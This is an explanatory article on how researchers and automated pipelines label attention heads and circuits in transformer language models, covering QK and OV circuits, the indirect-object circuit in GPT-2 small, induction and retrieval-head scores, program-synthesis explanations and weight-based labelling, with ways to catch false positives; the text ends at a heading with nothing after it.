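# Automated labelling of attention heads and candidate circuits, and how to catch its false positives

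## What a claim about an attention head says

Mechanistic interpretability studies how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network used in nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to the current one. Researchers often start studying what a model computes by labelling what its heads do, such as attending to the previous word or copying names.

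GPT-2 small, the 2019 model on which researchers developed many of these methods, has 12 layers of 12 heads, and a patient team can examine all 144 by hand. A large model has thousands, so researchers have written programs that score heads, label them and test the labels, and have recently given parts of this work to language models. These pipelines regularly label heads with functions they don't perform. To catch such errors, we need to know what must be true of a head for its label to be correct, and that takes a little arithmetic.

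### The arithmetic of one head

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out the description that most later work on heads uses. The model has a vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. This vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token and its position. Every head and every MLP then adds its output to it. MLPs are the other kind of unit in a layer, and each works on one position at a time.

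A head has four weight matrices, fixed once training ends. Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$. Three of the matrices turn this vector into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_j = W_Q x_j, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

To update position $i$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at every position up to and including $i$. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one:

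$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}$$

(Real models first divide each score by the square root of the key's length.) The head averages the values with these attention weights, and the fourth matrix, the output projection $W_O$, converts the average back to the size of the residual stream, where it joins what was there before:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$$

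As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a head reads the tokens "Mary and John". The residual stream has two entries, and the head uses a single number for each query, key and value (in GPT-2 small the sizes are 768 and 64). The weights are $W_Q = (0, 1)$, $W_K = (1, 0)$ and $W_V = (1, 1)$, and $W_O$ turns a number $r$ into the vector $(r, -r)$. The current token is "John", with residual stream (0, 1), so its query is 1.

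| Token | Residual stream | Key | Score | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.665 | 2 | 1.33 |
| and | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.245 | 2 | 0.49 |
| John | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 1 | 0.09 |

The weights are exp(2), exp(1) and exp(0), each divided by their sum of 11.11. The last column adds up to 1.91, most of which comes from "Mary". The output projection turns this total into (1.91, −1.91), and adding that to the residual stream at "John" changes it from (0, 1) to (1.91, −0.91).

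Textbooks and program code usually present the last step differently. They stack the averaged values of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this equals running the heads separately, giving each its own block of the large matrix, and adding up the results. This equivalence makes it reasonable to talk about single heads. However, anyone who edits the code can easily miss that, after multiplication by the large matrix, every entry of the layer's output can hold a contribution from every head.

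### Where a head looks and what it writes

The four matrices work only in pairs. The attention scores determine where the head attends, and they depend on $W_Q^T W_K$, which Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit. The output the head writes after attending to a token depends on $W_O W_V$, the OV circuit.

In the example, changing the signs of $W_V$ to (−1, −1) reverses the head's output to (−1.91, 1.91) but leaves the attention weights unchanged, with "Mary" at 0.665. If $W_V$ instead gives "Mary" a value of zero, two thirds of the attention goes to a token from which the head moves nothing. A plot of the attention weights looks the same in all three cases.

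The split also affects behaviour. Elhage and colleagues found heads in a one-layer model that attend from "in" and from "at" back to an earlier "keep", and then raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay". What the head writes depends only on the word it attended to, not on whether the current word is "in" or "at". A head that helps with "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" therefore also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

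A head label is a short claim about what a head does, and it can describe the QK circuit, the OV circuit, or both. "Previous-token head" describes the QK circuit and leaves open what the head writes. "Country to capital" describes the OV circuit. It means that the head raises the logit of "Paris" when it attends to "France", regardless of how often it attends there. Many labels describe both circuits, and people then tend to treat evidence for one as evidence for the whole label.

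In any layer after the first, the vectors that a head reads already contain the outputs of earlier heads, so its attention pattern can depend partly on those heads. For that reason, researchers often make claims about groups of heads.

### The indirect-object circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to whoever proposes it, carries out a particular behaviour. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, note two ways of drawing one: some researchers take features of the model's internal vectors as the nodes, others take components such as heads. Head labelling belongs with the second, and its standard example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who studied how GPT-2 small continues a line like this one:

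> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple procedure can produce it by finding the names, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the remaining one. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes that does roughly this, and three of the classes correspond to the steps.

Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the final word, "to". They attend to the second "John" and move the signal into the residual stream at "to", where it changes the queries of later heads called name movers. The name movers also act at "to", and they copy whichever earlier name they attend to into the prediction. With the S-inhibition heads' signal, they attend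 mostly to "Mary", at an average attention weight of 0.59. Without it, their attention shifts towards the first "John".

To measure any of this one needs a number for how strongly the model prefers "Mary". A language model ends by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, and a softmax over the logits gives the probabilities. The logit difference for this sentence is

$$\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

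The logit difference is positive when the model gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one. Anything that raises both logits equally, such as a general expectation that a person comes next, cancels out. Over 100,000 sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. The right name scored higher 99.3 per cent of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7 per cent for the same model on the same task. The two figures may well measure different things, since "Mary" can outscore "John" more easily than it can outscore every other token.

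Because the residual stream is a sum, the logit difference is also a sum of direct contributions from each component, apart from a rescaling step before the output. Wang and colleagues used this to find the name movers. They replaced one head's direct contribution at a time with the one it makes on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and recorded the change in logit difference. Replacing head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 (layer first, then head, counting from zero) caused a large drop, while replacing 10.7 or 11.10 caused a large rise. The last two are called "negative name movers" because they attend to the names much as name movers do but write in the opposite direction, like the toy head with its signs changed.

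The labels in this circuit are not equally well supported. For the name movers, the authors tested the OV half separately by passing names through each head's OV circuit and checking whether the same name appeared among the five top-scoring output tokens. The name did appear more than 95 per cent of the time, against under 20 per cent for an average head. For the duplicate-token heads, they confirmed the attention pattern on random text but said they had no time to examine the OV circuit.

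Two further cases show how much a head's behaviour depends on the input. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 pass the usual test for induction heads, which continue repeated text by attending to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. In the indirect-object circuit, they are another source of the signal that "John" is a repeat, though Wang and colleagues did not establish how they produce it. Head 0.10 fails the duplicate-token test on random tokens, but in ordinary web text it attends to the earlier occurrence of a repeated token if that token is a name.

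Finding this circuit is now weak evidence that a language-model agent can discover circuits, because the underlying model may already know it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit from memory.

### A ladder of claims

"Head 9.9 is a name mover" could mean several things, some of them much stronger claims than others. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ranks such claims from weakest to strongest as correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution, and mechanistic role. Huang gives this order in a single line, and the table below explains each level for a name mover. In the third row, ablation means replacing a component's output, for instance with zero or an average, to see what changes. Matched controls are an equal number of other heads, often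 from the same layers, that the researcher ablates for comparison. Held-out data are examples that the researcher didn't use to choose the heads.

| Rung | The claim for a name mover | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The more the head attends to a name, the more its output favours that name | Measurements on ordinary runs of the model |
| Decodability | The head's output contains enough information to identify the name | A small classifier, or probe, that recovers the name on examples outside its training data |
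| Intervention effect | Removing the head's output lowers the logit difference | A correctly built ablation whose effect exceeds that of matched controls on held-out data |
| Specific causal contribution | Removing it harms this task more than unrelated ones | The same ablation on other tasks, again with controls |
| Mechanistic role | The head attends to the name that is not a repeat and copies it to the output | Separate tests of the QK and OV circuits, and interventions whose direction the claim predicts |

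A model may not use the information that a probe can decode from its activations. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can train successful probes on activations that have no causal connection to the output. For example, a head may write a name into a part of the residual stream that no later component reads. Probing studies reported many findings of decodable information between 2016 and 2019, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still think the field must consider carefully what follows from the mere presence of information in a network.

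On the third rung, the researcher begins to intervene on the model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts interpretability questions by computer scientist Judea Pearl's older and coarser ladder of association, intervention and counterfactuals. Huang's first two rungs both count as association on Pearl's ladder, while ablation and activation patching (inserting a component's value from a run on a different prompt) both count as intervention. Huang's version is more useful for heads because, unlike Pearl's, it distinguishes between showing that removing a head had some effect and showing that it harmed a particular task.

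In Huang's own experiment on GPT-2 small, ablating five selected heads hurt a word-copying task far more than ablating random sets of five, and the result held on fresh examples. This result establishes the third rung. The evidence that copying suffered more than an unrelated arithmetic task was weak, and weaker still in a larger rerun. Huang therefore does not claim the fourth rung and explicitly declines to say that the heads "compute induction".

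Wang and colleagues still provide a good example of fifth-rung evidence. They replaced the S-inhibition heads' output with output from sentences in which the signals for the repeated name's identity and position both pointed the wrong way. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now preferred "John" about as firmly as it had preferred "Mary". They also reasoned that a mechanism that detects repeated names should do worse when both names repeat. When an extra sentence about Mary in the middle made both names repeat, the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence was about John.

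The rungs are not strictly cumulative, though, so a missing rung is a reason to re-examine a claim but only sometimes refutes it. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. Anyone relying on the third rung alone would have dismissed the three heads with the clearest role in the circuit. A specificity test can also count against a correct label. A head that attends to the previous token may serve dozens of tasks, and ablating it would harm them all even though the label is right.

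Labels obscure these differences because nearly every label is worded as the strongest kind of claim. "Name mover" and "induction head" each name a function, but a pipeline can assign them based on a correlation alone. Sharkey and colleagues want such descriptions treated as hypotheses until someone has validated them, and they think researchers in the field often mistake hypotheses for conclusions.

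### Four kinds of false positive

A false positive is a head or circuit that someone has credited with a function it does not perform, or performs only on the inputs examined. It comes in four kinds:

- A pattern without a function: the head attends exactly as its label predicts, but what it writes makes no difference to the behaviour.
- An effect produced by the test itself: the model gets worse because of how the researcher intervened, as in code that Huang audited, which zeroed a slice of the layer's output after the output projection had already mixed the heads, and so removed a little of many heads instead of all of one.
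- A real but non-specific effect: ablating the head does harm the task, and harms unrelated tasks about as much.
- A label that holds only on the inputs examined: the head behaves as described on the test sentences and does something else, or nothing, on other text.

A check that exposes one kind of false positive may miss another. For example, matched controls will not reveal that a label fails on other text, and testing on a wider range of text will not reveal that the code ablates the wrong numbers.

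### The pipeline in outline

An automated pipeline has five steps. First, a program scores every head, either from its attention patterns on chosen text or directly from its weights. Second, it labels each head whose score is high enough. Third, it selects the high-scoring heads for a given behaviour as a candidate set for causal testing. The labels already have their final wording at this point, although nobody has intervened on the model. Fourth, the pipeline ablates the candidate set and measures the damage to the task. Careful designers include matched controls and held-out data in this step, and they may also check faithfulness, meaning how closely the set reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything else is ablated. Fifth, a person or a language-model agent reviews the finished report and decides how much of each label's original claim the evidence supports.

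## Labelling heads from their attention patterns

The cheapest way to label a head is to run the model on specially built text and see where the head attends. The researcher chooses probe inputs on which a head of a certain type should attend to predictable positions, and a program computes, for every head, how much of its attention lands there. Any head that scores above some threshold gets the label. One run of the model yields the attention weights of all its heads at once, so a thousand heads take hardly more effort than a dozen. (Scores computed from a head's weights need no probe inputs, but they have problems of their own.)

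### Three scores on repeated text

A single kind of probe input will do for three of the commonest labels. It consists of a start token at position 0, then $N$ random tokens, then the same $N$ tokens again. Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026), in *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*, use 50 random tokens and average over 40 such sequences. Writing $A_{ij}$ for the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, as before, the scores are

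$$\text{previous-token} = \frac{1}{2N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{2N} A_{i,\,i-1}$$

$$\text{duplicate-token} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=N+1}^{2N} A_{i,\,i-N}$$

$$\text{prefix-matching} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=N+1}^{2N-1} A_{i,\,i-N+1}$$

The first is the average attention from each token to the one just before it. The second is the average attention from each token in the second copy to the same token in the first copy. The third is the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first copy, and researchers use it to find induction heads.

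Suppose the random tokens are "river seven clock paint". The model reads the start token and then "river seven clock paint river seven clock paint". With four tokens, the prefix-matching score uses three positions in the second copy. An imaginary head might distribute its attention there as follows:

| Current token | Start token | Same word, first copy | Word that followed it | Previous token | Elsewhere |
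|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 (seven) | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| seven | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.60 (clock) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| clock | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 (paint) | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The prefix-matching score is (0.80 + 0.60 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.60. Over the same three rows, the head's attention averages 0.05 on the duplicate token and 0.03 on the previous token. A program labels the head an induction head if its threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.7.

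Versions of the score differ. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) repeats 50 random tokens four times instead of twice and averages over five sequences. A token in the last copy then has three earlier positions that count as correct, and a program could either add up or average the attention to them. These choices give quite different numbers for the same head, so a threshold chosen for one implementation may not suit another.

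### Why the tokens are random

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. In ordinary prose, a head can attend to the right token without detecting any repetition, by attending to earlier words that would fit after the current one. If an article about Mary Smith comes to another "Mary", a head that attends to surnames will attend to "Smith". In a random sequence, no token fits better than any other, so the head can only rely on the repetition. Crosbie and Shutova also exclude the most common and the rarest 4 per cent of tokens.

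A head's score on random tokens, whether high or low, is not evidence about its behaviour on ordinary text, as the preference of head 0.10 in GPT-2 small for repeated names shows. Heads can also do more than their label implies. Olsson and colleagues found heads that pass the narrow test and also help with translation, where no literal repetition occurs.

The score also doesn't show how the head finds the right token. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Li, Benna and colleagues, 2024) describes two mechanisms known from two-layer models. In one, a previous-token head in the first layer writes into each position which token came before it, and the induction head attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current one. In the other, a duplicate-token head writes the position of an earlier occurrence of the current token into the current position,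 and the induction head attends to the position after that occurrence. Both mechanisms give the same attention pattern and therefore the same score, so extending the label into a circuit still requires finding out which earlier head is involved.

The prefix-matching score covers only the QK half of the label. Olsson and colleagues' definition also requires copying, meaning that the head's output must raise the logit of the token it attends to. Crosbie and Shutova leave copying out because, they argue, a high prefix-matching score picks out induction heads specifically, while less relevant heads often copy too. They say in a footnote that their score is a proxy and that a true induction head needs mechanistic verification, but they still call the high scorers "induction heads" for simplicity. A program that reads only the main text, or only the table of scores, will miss this caveat.

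### Where to put the threshold

Olsson and colleagues describe the scores as a continuum, but with a clear subset of heads far above chance. Crosbie and Shutova's results for Llama-3-8B look similar. About 3 per cent of its 1,024 heads score 0.3 or above, and the highest reach 0.98.

A score of 0.3 is about twenty times what a head would get by spreading its attention evenly over all earlier tokens, which is about 0.016 on these sequences. Even on text designed to bring out the pattern, though, a head with this score sends 70 per cent of its attention elsewhere. It is fair to say that the head attends to induction targets far more than chance, but calling it an "induction head" suggests rather more than that.

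For their experiments, Crosbie and Shutova select by rank, taking the top 1 per cent of heads and then the top 3 per cent. In Llama-3-8B, that means about 10 heads under one rule and 31 under the other, so two thirds of the labels depend on a choice that has nothing to do with the model. Fedorchenko and Alumäe also use two cut-offs, the top ten heads for one experiment and the top 3 per cent for another:

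| Model | Top ten | Top 3 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 10 | 20 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 10 | 6 |
| Ministral 3-3B | 10 | 25 |

Four heads in Gemma therefore count as induction heads in the first experiment but not in the second, while fifteen in Ministral count only in the second. This is fine if the cut-off only picks heads to test, but it becomes a problem when a report presents the selected heads as *the* induction heads of the model. A rule based on rank also selects its full quota of heads from any network, even an untrained one with no induction heads, whereas a fixed threshold can select none. With either rule, a pipeline should keep the score next to the label and show how many labels survive a stricter cut-off.

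### Retrieval heads

Some scores compare the attended token with what the model actually generates. The best known is for retrieval heads, which copy a fact from a long text into an answer. The researcher hides a short passage, the "needle", in a long stretch of irrelevant text and asks a question that the needle answers. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) sets out the usual criterion, which goes back to earlier work by Wu and colleagues. At each step $t$ of the answer, let $j^*$ be the position to which the head attends most. The head counts as retrieving at that step if

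$$j^* \text{ lies in the needle} \quad \text{and} \quad \text{token at } j^* = \text{token generated at } t$$

A head's retrieval score is how often it meets both conditions. For example, the answer might be "blue seven four". If the head attends most to "blue" and "seven" as the model produces them, but to the start token as the model produces "four", it copies two of the three tokens. Heads that score above a threshold get the label. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) treats this threshold as a hyper-parameter, a setting the researcher chooses.

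The whole model produces the output, so comparing a head's attention with that output doesn't test both of the head's circuits. If a head attends to "blue" while other heads do the copying, it will score as well as they do.

The criterion also misses heads that write something other than the token they attend to. For example, the needle might be "Anna lives beside the Eiffel Tower" and the question "Which city does Anna live in?" A head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and promotes "Paris" helps answer the question, but it scores zero because "Paris" isn't in the needle. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) raises this objection for paraphrase and reasoning, and also cites evidence that heads selected for copying generalise poorly across domains.

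*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) proposes scoring heads by how much they contribute to the answer's logit from the needle, compared with a baseline from the rest of the context. This finds non-literal retrieval heads as well as literal copiers. However, related information elsewhere in the context raises the baseline, which lowers the score of heads that gather meaning broadly.

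Two scores for retrieval heads can rank the same heads differently. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) compares a score based on how often a head's top attention at the answer position falls on the needle with a stricter one based on attention from the emitted answer tokens back to the needle. On the language model OLMo, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.54, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. On another model, Qwen, 86 per cent of heads had a score of exactly zero, so there was little to rank. The paper's main contrast between the two models was in the same direction under both scores. A finding about retrieval heads as a group may therefore be more reliable than the claim that any particular head is one.

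### Programs that predict attention

For all these scores, someone has to think of the label first. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, instead have a language model propose the description as a Python program that takes a sentence and returns a complete attention matrix. Unlike a phrase such as "attends to the subject", a program makes a definite prediction for every pair of tokens, and a researcher can check all of them.

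Hayes and colleagues studied four models with 1,664 heads in total: BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-3B. For each head, they recorded attention on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and kept the largest 2.5 per cent of the weights. They listed these as pairs of tokens in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens and asked a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, for a program that reproduces the pattern. The program could use standard tools for grammatical analysis. The language model could then revise the program once, after seeing the sentences on which it had done best and worst, and they kept whichever version did better on held-out stories. The programs for all four models cost about $150.

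They measure the match between the real attention matrix $A$ and the program's prediction $\hat{A}$ by intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

Every row of both matrices sums to one, so if the program puts a share $m$ of the attention in the right places on average, the IoU is $m/(2-m)$. An IoU of 0.70 means that about 82 per cent of the attention is where the program predicts.

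In a final step, Hayes and colleagues tried every program in the library on every head and assigned each head the best one. For 95.8 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9 per cent of those in TinyLlama, the best program was one that the language model had written for some other head. The gain was large, too:

| Model | Heads | Mean IoU, own program (appendix) | Mean IoU, best program (appendix) | Mean IoU, best program (main text) |
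|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | not reported | not reported | 0.79 |

The averages in the main text differ from those in the appendix, and Hayes and colleagues don't explain why. They also conclude that larger models are easier to fit, but in the appendix they describe the scores for Llama as "generally moderate" compared with those for GPT-2. It seems safest to rely on the lower figures and leave open whether larger models are easier to fit.

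Re-ranking improves accuracy but makes it harder to treat the programs as explanations, because the program that best fits a head is almost always one the language model wrote to describe a different head. Many of the best-fitting programs are also very simple. In GPT-2, a large share of heads get programs that attend mainly to the first token. Such a program can score well while missing whatever is interesting about the head. For example, if a head puts 85 per cent of its attention on the first token and uses the other 15 per cent to link verbs to their subjects, a program that always attends to the first token has an IoU of 0.74 with that head.

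### Replacing heads with their programs

A researcher can also test a program by running the model with the program's matrix in place of the head's attention. The head's OV circuit still determines what it writes, so this tests only where the head attends. Hayes and colleagues replaced heads in this way, starting with those whose programs had the highest IoU. With 25 per cent of the heads replaced, perplexity on the stories (a measure of prediction error) rose by as little as 16 per cent on average. On six question-answering benchmarks, replacing 30 to 40 per cent of heads did no significant harm.

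Whether this is impressive depends on what else one could have done to the same heads. When Hayes and colleagues gave heads programs from the wrong category, perplexity rose by more than 1,000 per cent before a tenth of the heads had gone. This is a weak comparison, though, since forcing a head that normally rests on the first token to attend to real words may do more damage than removing it. (The categories also overlapped more than the researchers' own check allowed.)

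Setting the heads' output to zero is a more demanding comparison. In GPT-2 and Llama, programs did better than zeroing on perplexity at every level tested, which is evidence that they capture something of what the heads do. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or zeroed. On the question-answering benchmarks, they gave nearly the same results until about half the heads in GPT-2 and a third of those in TinyLlama had been replaced or zeroed. Hayes and colleagues interpret this to mean that the heads programs match best are largely ones that contribute little to the model's performance.

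They nevertheless conclude that the method can "almost completely capture the functional role" of up to 30 to 40 per cent of heads. This is hard to reconcile with the comparison, because if deleting a head does no measurable harm on a benchmark, replacing it with a program without harm doesn't show that the program captures the head's function. The better evidence comes from heads further down the order, where deleting a head lowers performance more than replacing it with a program does.

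### Discovering patterns at scale

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, sort attention patterns by appearance, without using descriptions. They treat each attention matrix as a 256-by-256-token greyscale image and train an image model to fill in hidden patches. To do this well, the image model has to learn which shapes tend to occur. They first had to put the attention weights on a logarithmic scale, because a few tokens receive most of the attention and the image model otherwise failed to reconstruct the rest.

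Katzy and colleagues applied this method to StarCoder2, a family of models for program code, using 110,000 inputs per model, nearly all of them Java code. The smallest model has 720 heads, so it produced 79.2 million patterns. The trained image model turns each pattern into a short vector, and a clustering program groups each head's vectors separately. The clusters include the diagonals typical of induction heads, vertical lines where many positions attend to one token, and nested squares along the diagonal, which the team had not seen described before.

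A pattern that appears whatever the model reads would reveal little about the text or the task. To check for such patterns, Katzy and colleagues fed the models 256 tokens of noise, drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. Few recognisable structures remained. One pattern still resembled the induction diagonals, but the squares vanished, so the researchers suggest that squares may be a strong sign of meaningful computation.

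The noise test is a useful control that other pipelines could easily adopt. However, it shows only that a pattern depends on the input, and such a pattern may still have no function. The test can also make a working head appear inactive. For example, random tokens seldom repeat, so an induction head has nothing to match. The prefix-matching test avoids this problem by repeating its random tokens. Katzy and colleagues present their method as a way to find heads that deserve closer study, and say it identifies patterns without explaining them.

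Their clusters also bear on whether a head should have a single label, because many heads fall into different clusters on different inputs, especially in the later layers of the 7-billion-parameter model. This variation is more than noise, since a classifier given each head's cluster on an input could predict whether the model's completion was correct. Its accuracy was 55 to 70 per cent, depending on the task, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

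### Attention to the first token

Attention weights must sum to one, so a head has to attend somewhere even when no token matches its pattern. Many heads then attend to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Head 5.1 has the highest induction score in GPT-2 small, according to Li and colleagues. It attends mostly to the start token throughout the first copy of the random sequence and shows the induction pattern only in the second copy, where there are earlier occurrences to match. Averaging over the whole sequence would give a strong induction head a mediocre score.

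Leaving out the start token can also distort a head's score. Olsson and colleagues omitted it by mistake from one of their tests, and some heads that matched prefixes on real text got anomalously low scores.

One common remedy is to ignore attention to the start token and rescale the remaining weights so that they sum to one. For the imaginary head in the table above, this raises the prefix-matching score from 0.60 to 0.83, which arguably better describes what the head does when it is active. But rescaling can also give a high score to a head that is hardly ever active. A head that puts 98 per cent of its attention on the start token and 1.5 per cent on the previous token gets a rescaled previous-token score of 0.75. A pipeline that rescales should therefore report how much attention it discarded.

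### Similar patterns, different functions

Two heads can have similar attention patterns but opposite effects on the output, like the name movers and negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that score well on prefix matching but negatively on copying, which means they lower the logit of the token that induction would predict. A pipeline that follows Crosbie and Shutova's shortcut of scoring only prefix matching would label them induction heads.

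Fedorchenko and Alumäe give an unusually clear example of two heads that work as a pair, which neither their attention patterns nor their labels reveal. They studied language models that receive a speech recording as a series of vectors and produce a transcript. In Llama 3.2-3B, heads 8.8 and 8.6 share their keys and values, and both put at least half their attention on the speech, so "attends to the speech" is true of each. But their outputs point in nearly opposite directions, with a median cosine of about −0.73 (−1 would be exact opposition). Where both attend to the same irrelevant stretch of speech, their outputs largely cancel, and the remainder is concentrated on the word just transcribed. Blocking only head 8.8 from the speech raised the word error rate from under 4 per cent to between 45 and 56 per cent, while blocking both heads raised it to between 4 and 7 per cent.

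### The case of head 2.6

Previous-token heads should be the easiest to label, since their target is always the token immediately before. Tigges and colleagues (2024) labelled head 2.6 a previous-token head in their study of the indirect-object task in Pythia-160M. When Haklay and colleagues later had a language-model agent examine the same circuit, its experiments did not consistently show head 2.6 attending to the previous token. Scoring the agent against the published label would have counted this as an error.

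In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, the researchers instead tested the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. The previous token received the highest attention in only 42 per cent of cases. The researchers question whether the head should carry its label, but they do not call the label false. They found something similar in a LLaMA-7B circuit that tracks which object is in which box. The published account of that circuit includes a large group of "value fetcher" heads, several of which did not behave consistently as described.

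Head 2.6 gave its top attention to the previous token in 42 per cent of cases. A head with no preference would reach a far lower figure on all but very short texts, so the pattern the original researchers found is real, but their label implies that the head always does something it does less than half the time. How misleading the label is depends on where the top attention went in the other 58 per cent of cases. If it went to the first token, the head may be a previous-token head that is often idle, and the label needs only a qualification. If it went to other words, the head does something else more often than it attends to the previous token. A pipeline that required top attention on the previous token in 40 per cent of cases would have kept the label, but a 50 per cent threshold would have removed it.

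## Labelling heads from weights and embedding similarity

A score based on attention patterns depends on the text the researcher chose, and it doesn't show what the head writes. Both problems are reasons to look at the head's weights, which are the same for every input and include the OV circuit. But weights are only arrays of numbers, so to label the head, a researcher has to compare them with something whose meaning is already known, usually the vectors the model uses for words.

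### The OV circuit as a table of words

Each token's logit is the dot product of the final residual stream with a vector for that token. These vectors make up the unembedding matrix. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector from inside the model to see which tokens get the highest logits.

Suppose a head attends fully to token $s$, and the residual stream there still contains only the token's embedding $e_s$. The head then writes $W_O W_V e_s$. If $u_t$ is the unembedding vector of token $t$, the head's direct effect on the logit of $t$ is

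$$M_{st} = u_t \cdot W_O W_V e_s$$

Computing this for every pair of tokens gives a table with a row for each token the head might attend to and a column for each token it might promote.

In a toy version of a country-to-capital head, the residual stream has three entries. The first is for French things, the second for Egyptian things, and the third is positive for countries and negative for capitals. Each token's embedding and unembedding vectors are the same. The OV matrix keeps the first two entries and reverses the sign of the third, so when the head attends to "France", (1, 0, 1), it writes (1, 0, −1), which is the vector for "Paris".

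| Attended token | Its vector | France | Egypt | Paris | Cairo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Egypt | (0, 1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Paris | (1, 0, −1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Cairo | (0, 1, −1) | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The highest number in the "France" row is under "Paris", and the highest in the "Egypt" row is under "Cairo", so the label is correct. But the last two rows show that the head also turns capitals into countries, which a researcher who looked only at countries would miss.

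GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the table has about 2.5 billion entries per head. The table is also an approximation, because it leaves out bias terms, the rescaling before the output and everything that later layers do with the head's output. Earlier layers have also changed the vector at the position of "France" a good deal by the time a head in layer 20 reads it.

### Scoring heads for a known operation

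Wang and colleagues used a calculation of this kind to check name movers that they had already found by other means. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, turned it into MAPS, a method for labelling every head in a model. They first pass the embeddings through the model's first MLP to allow for the changes in early layers, except for Llama-3.1 70B, where they got better results without this step.

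For a known operation $R$, they collect a set $D_R$ of word pairs such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo). A head's score is the share of pairs for which the second word is among the $k$ highest entries in the first word's row:

$$\phi_R = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (s,t) \text{ in } D_R \text{ with } t \text{ in the top } k \text{ of row } s}{\text{number of pairs in } D_R}$$

With $k = 1$, the toy head scores 1 for country to capital. For most operations, Elhelo and Geva use $k = 10$, or 25 for the Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary. They label a head with an operation if the head scores at least 15 per cent on it. They look at the lowest entries in the row instead to find heads that suppress a word.

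The tests covered 20 operations: five algorithmic (such as copying a word or giving its first letter), five factual, eight linguistic (such as changing a verb to its past tense) and two translation. The six models were GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama-3.1 8B and 70B. Many heads received several labels. In GPT-2 xl, 38 per cent of the labelled heads had labels from more than one of the four categories, compared with 11 per cent in Llama-3.1 70B.

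The threshold is low for labels that sound so general. Elhelo and Geva removed words that the model splits into several tokens, which left 32 country–capital pairs for the Pythia models. A Pythia head therefore counts as a country-to-capital head if its top ten words include the right capital for five of the 32 countries.

### Do the labelled heads matter?

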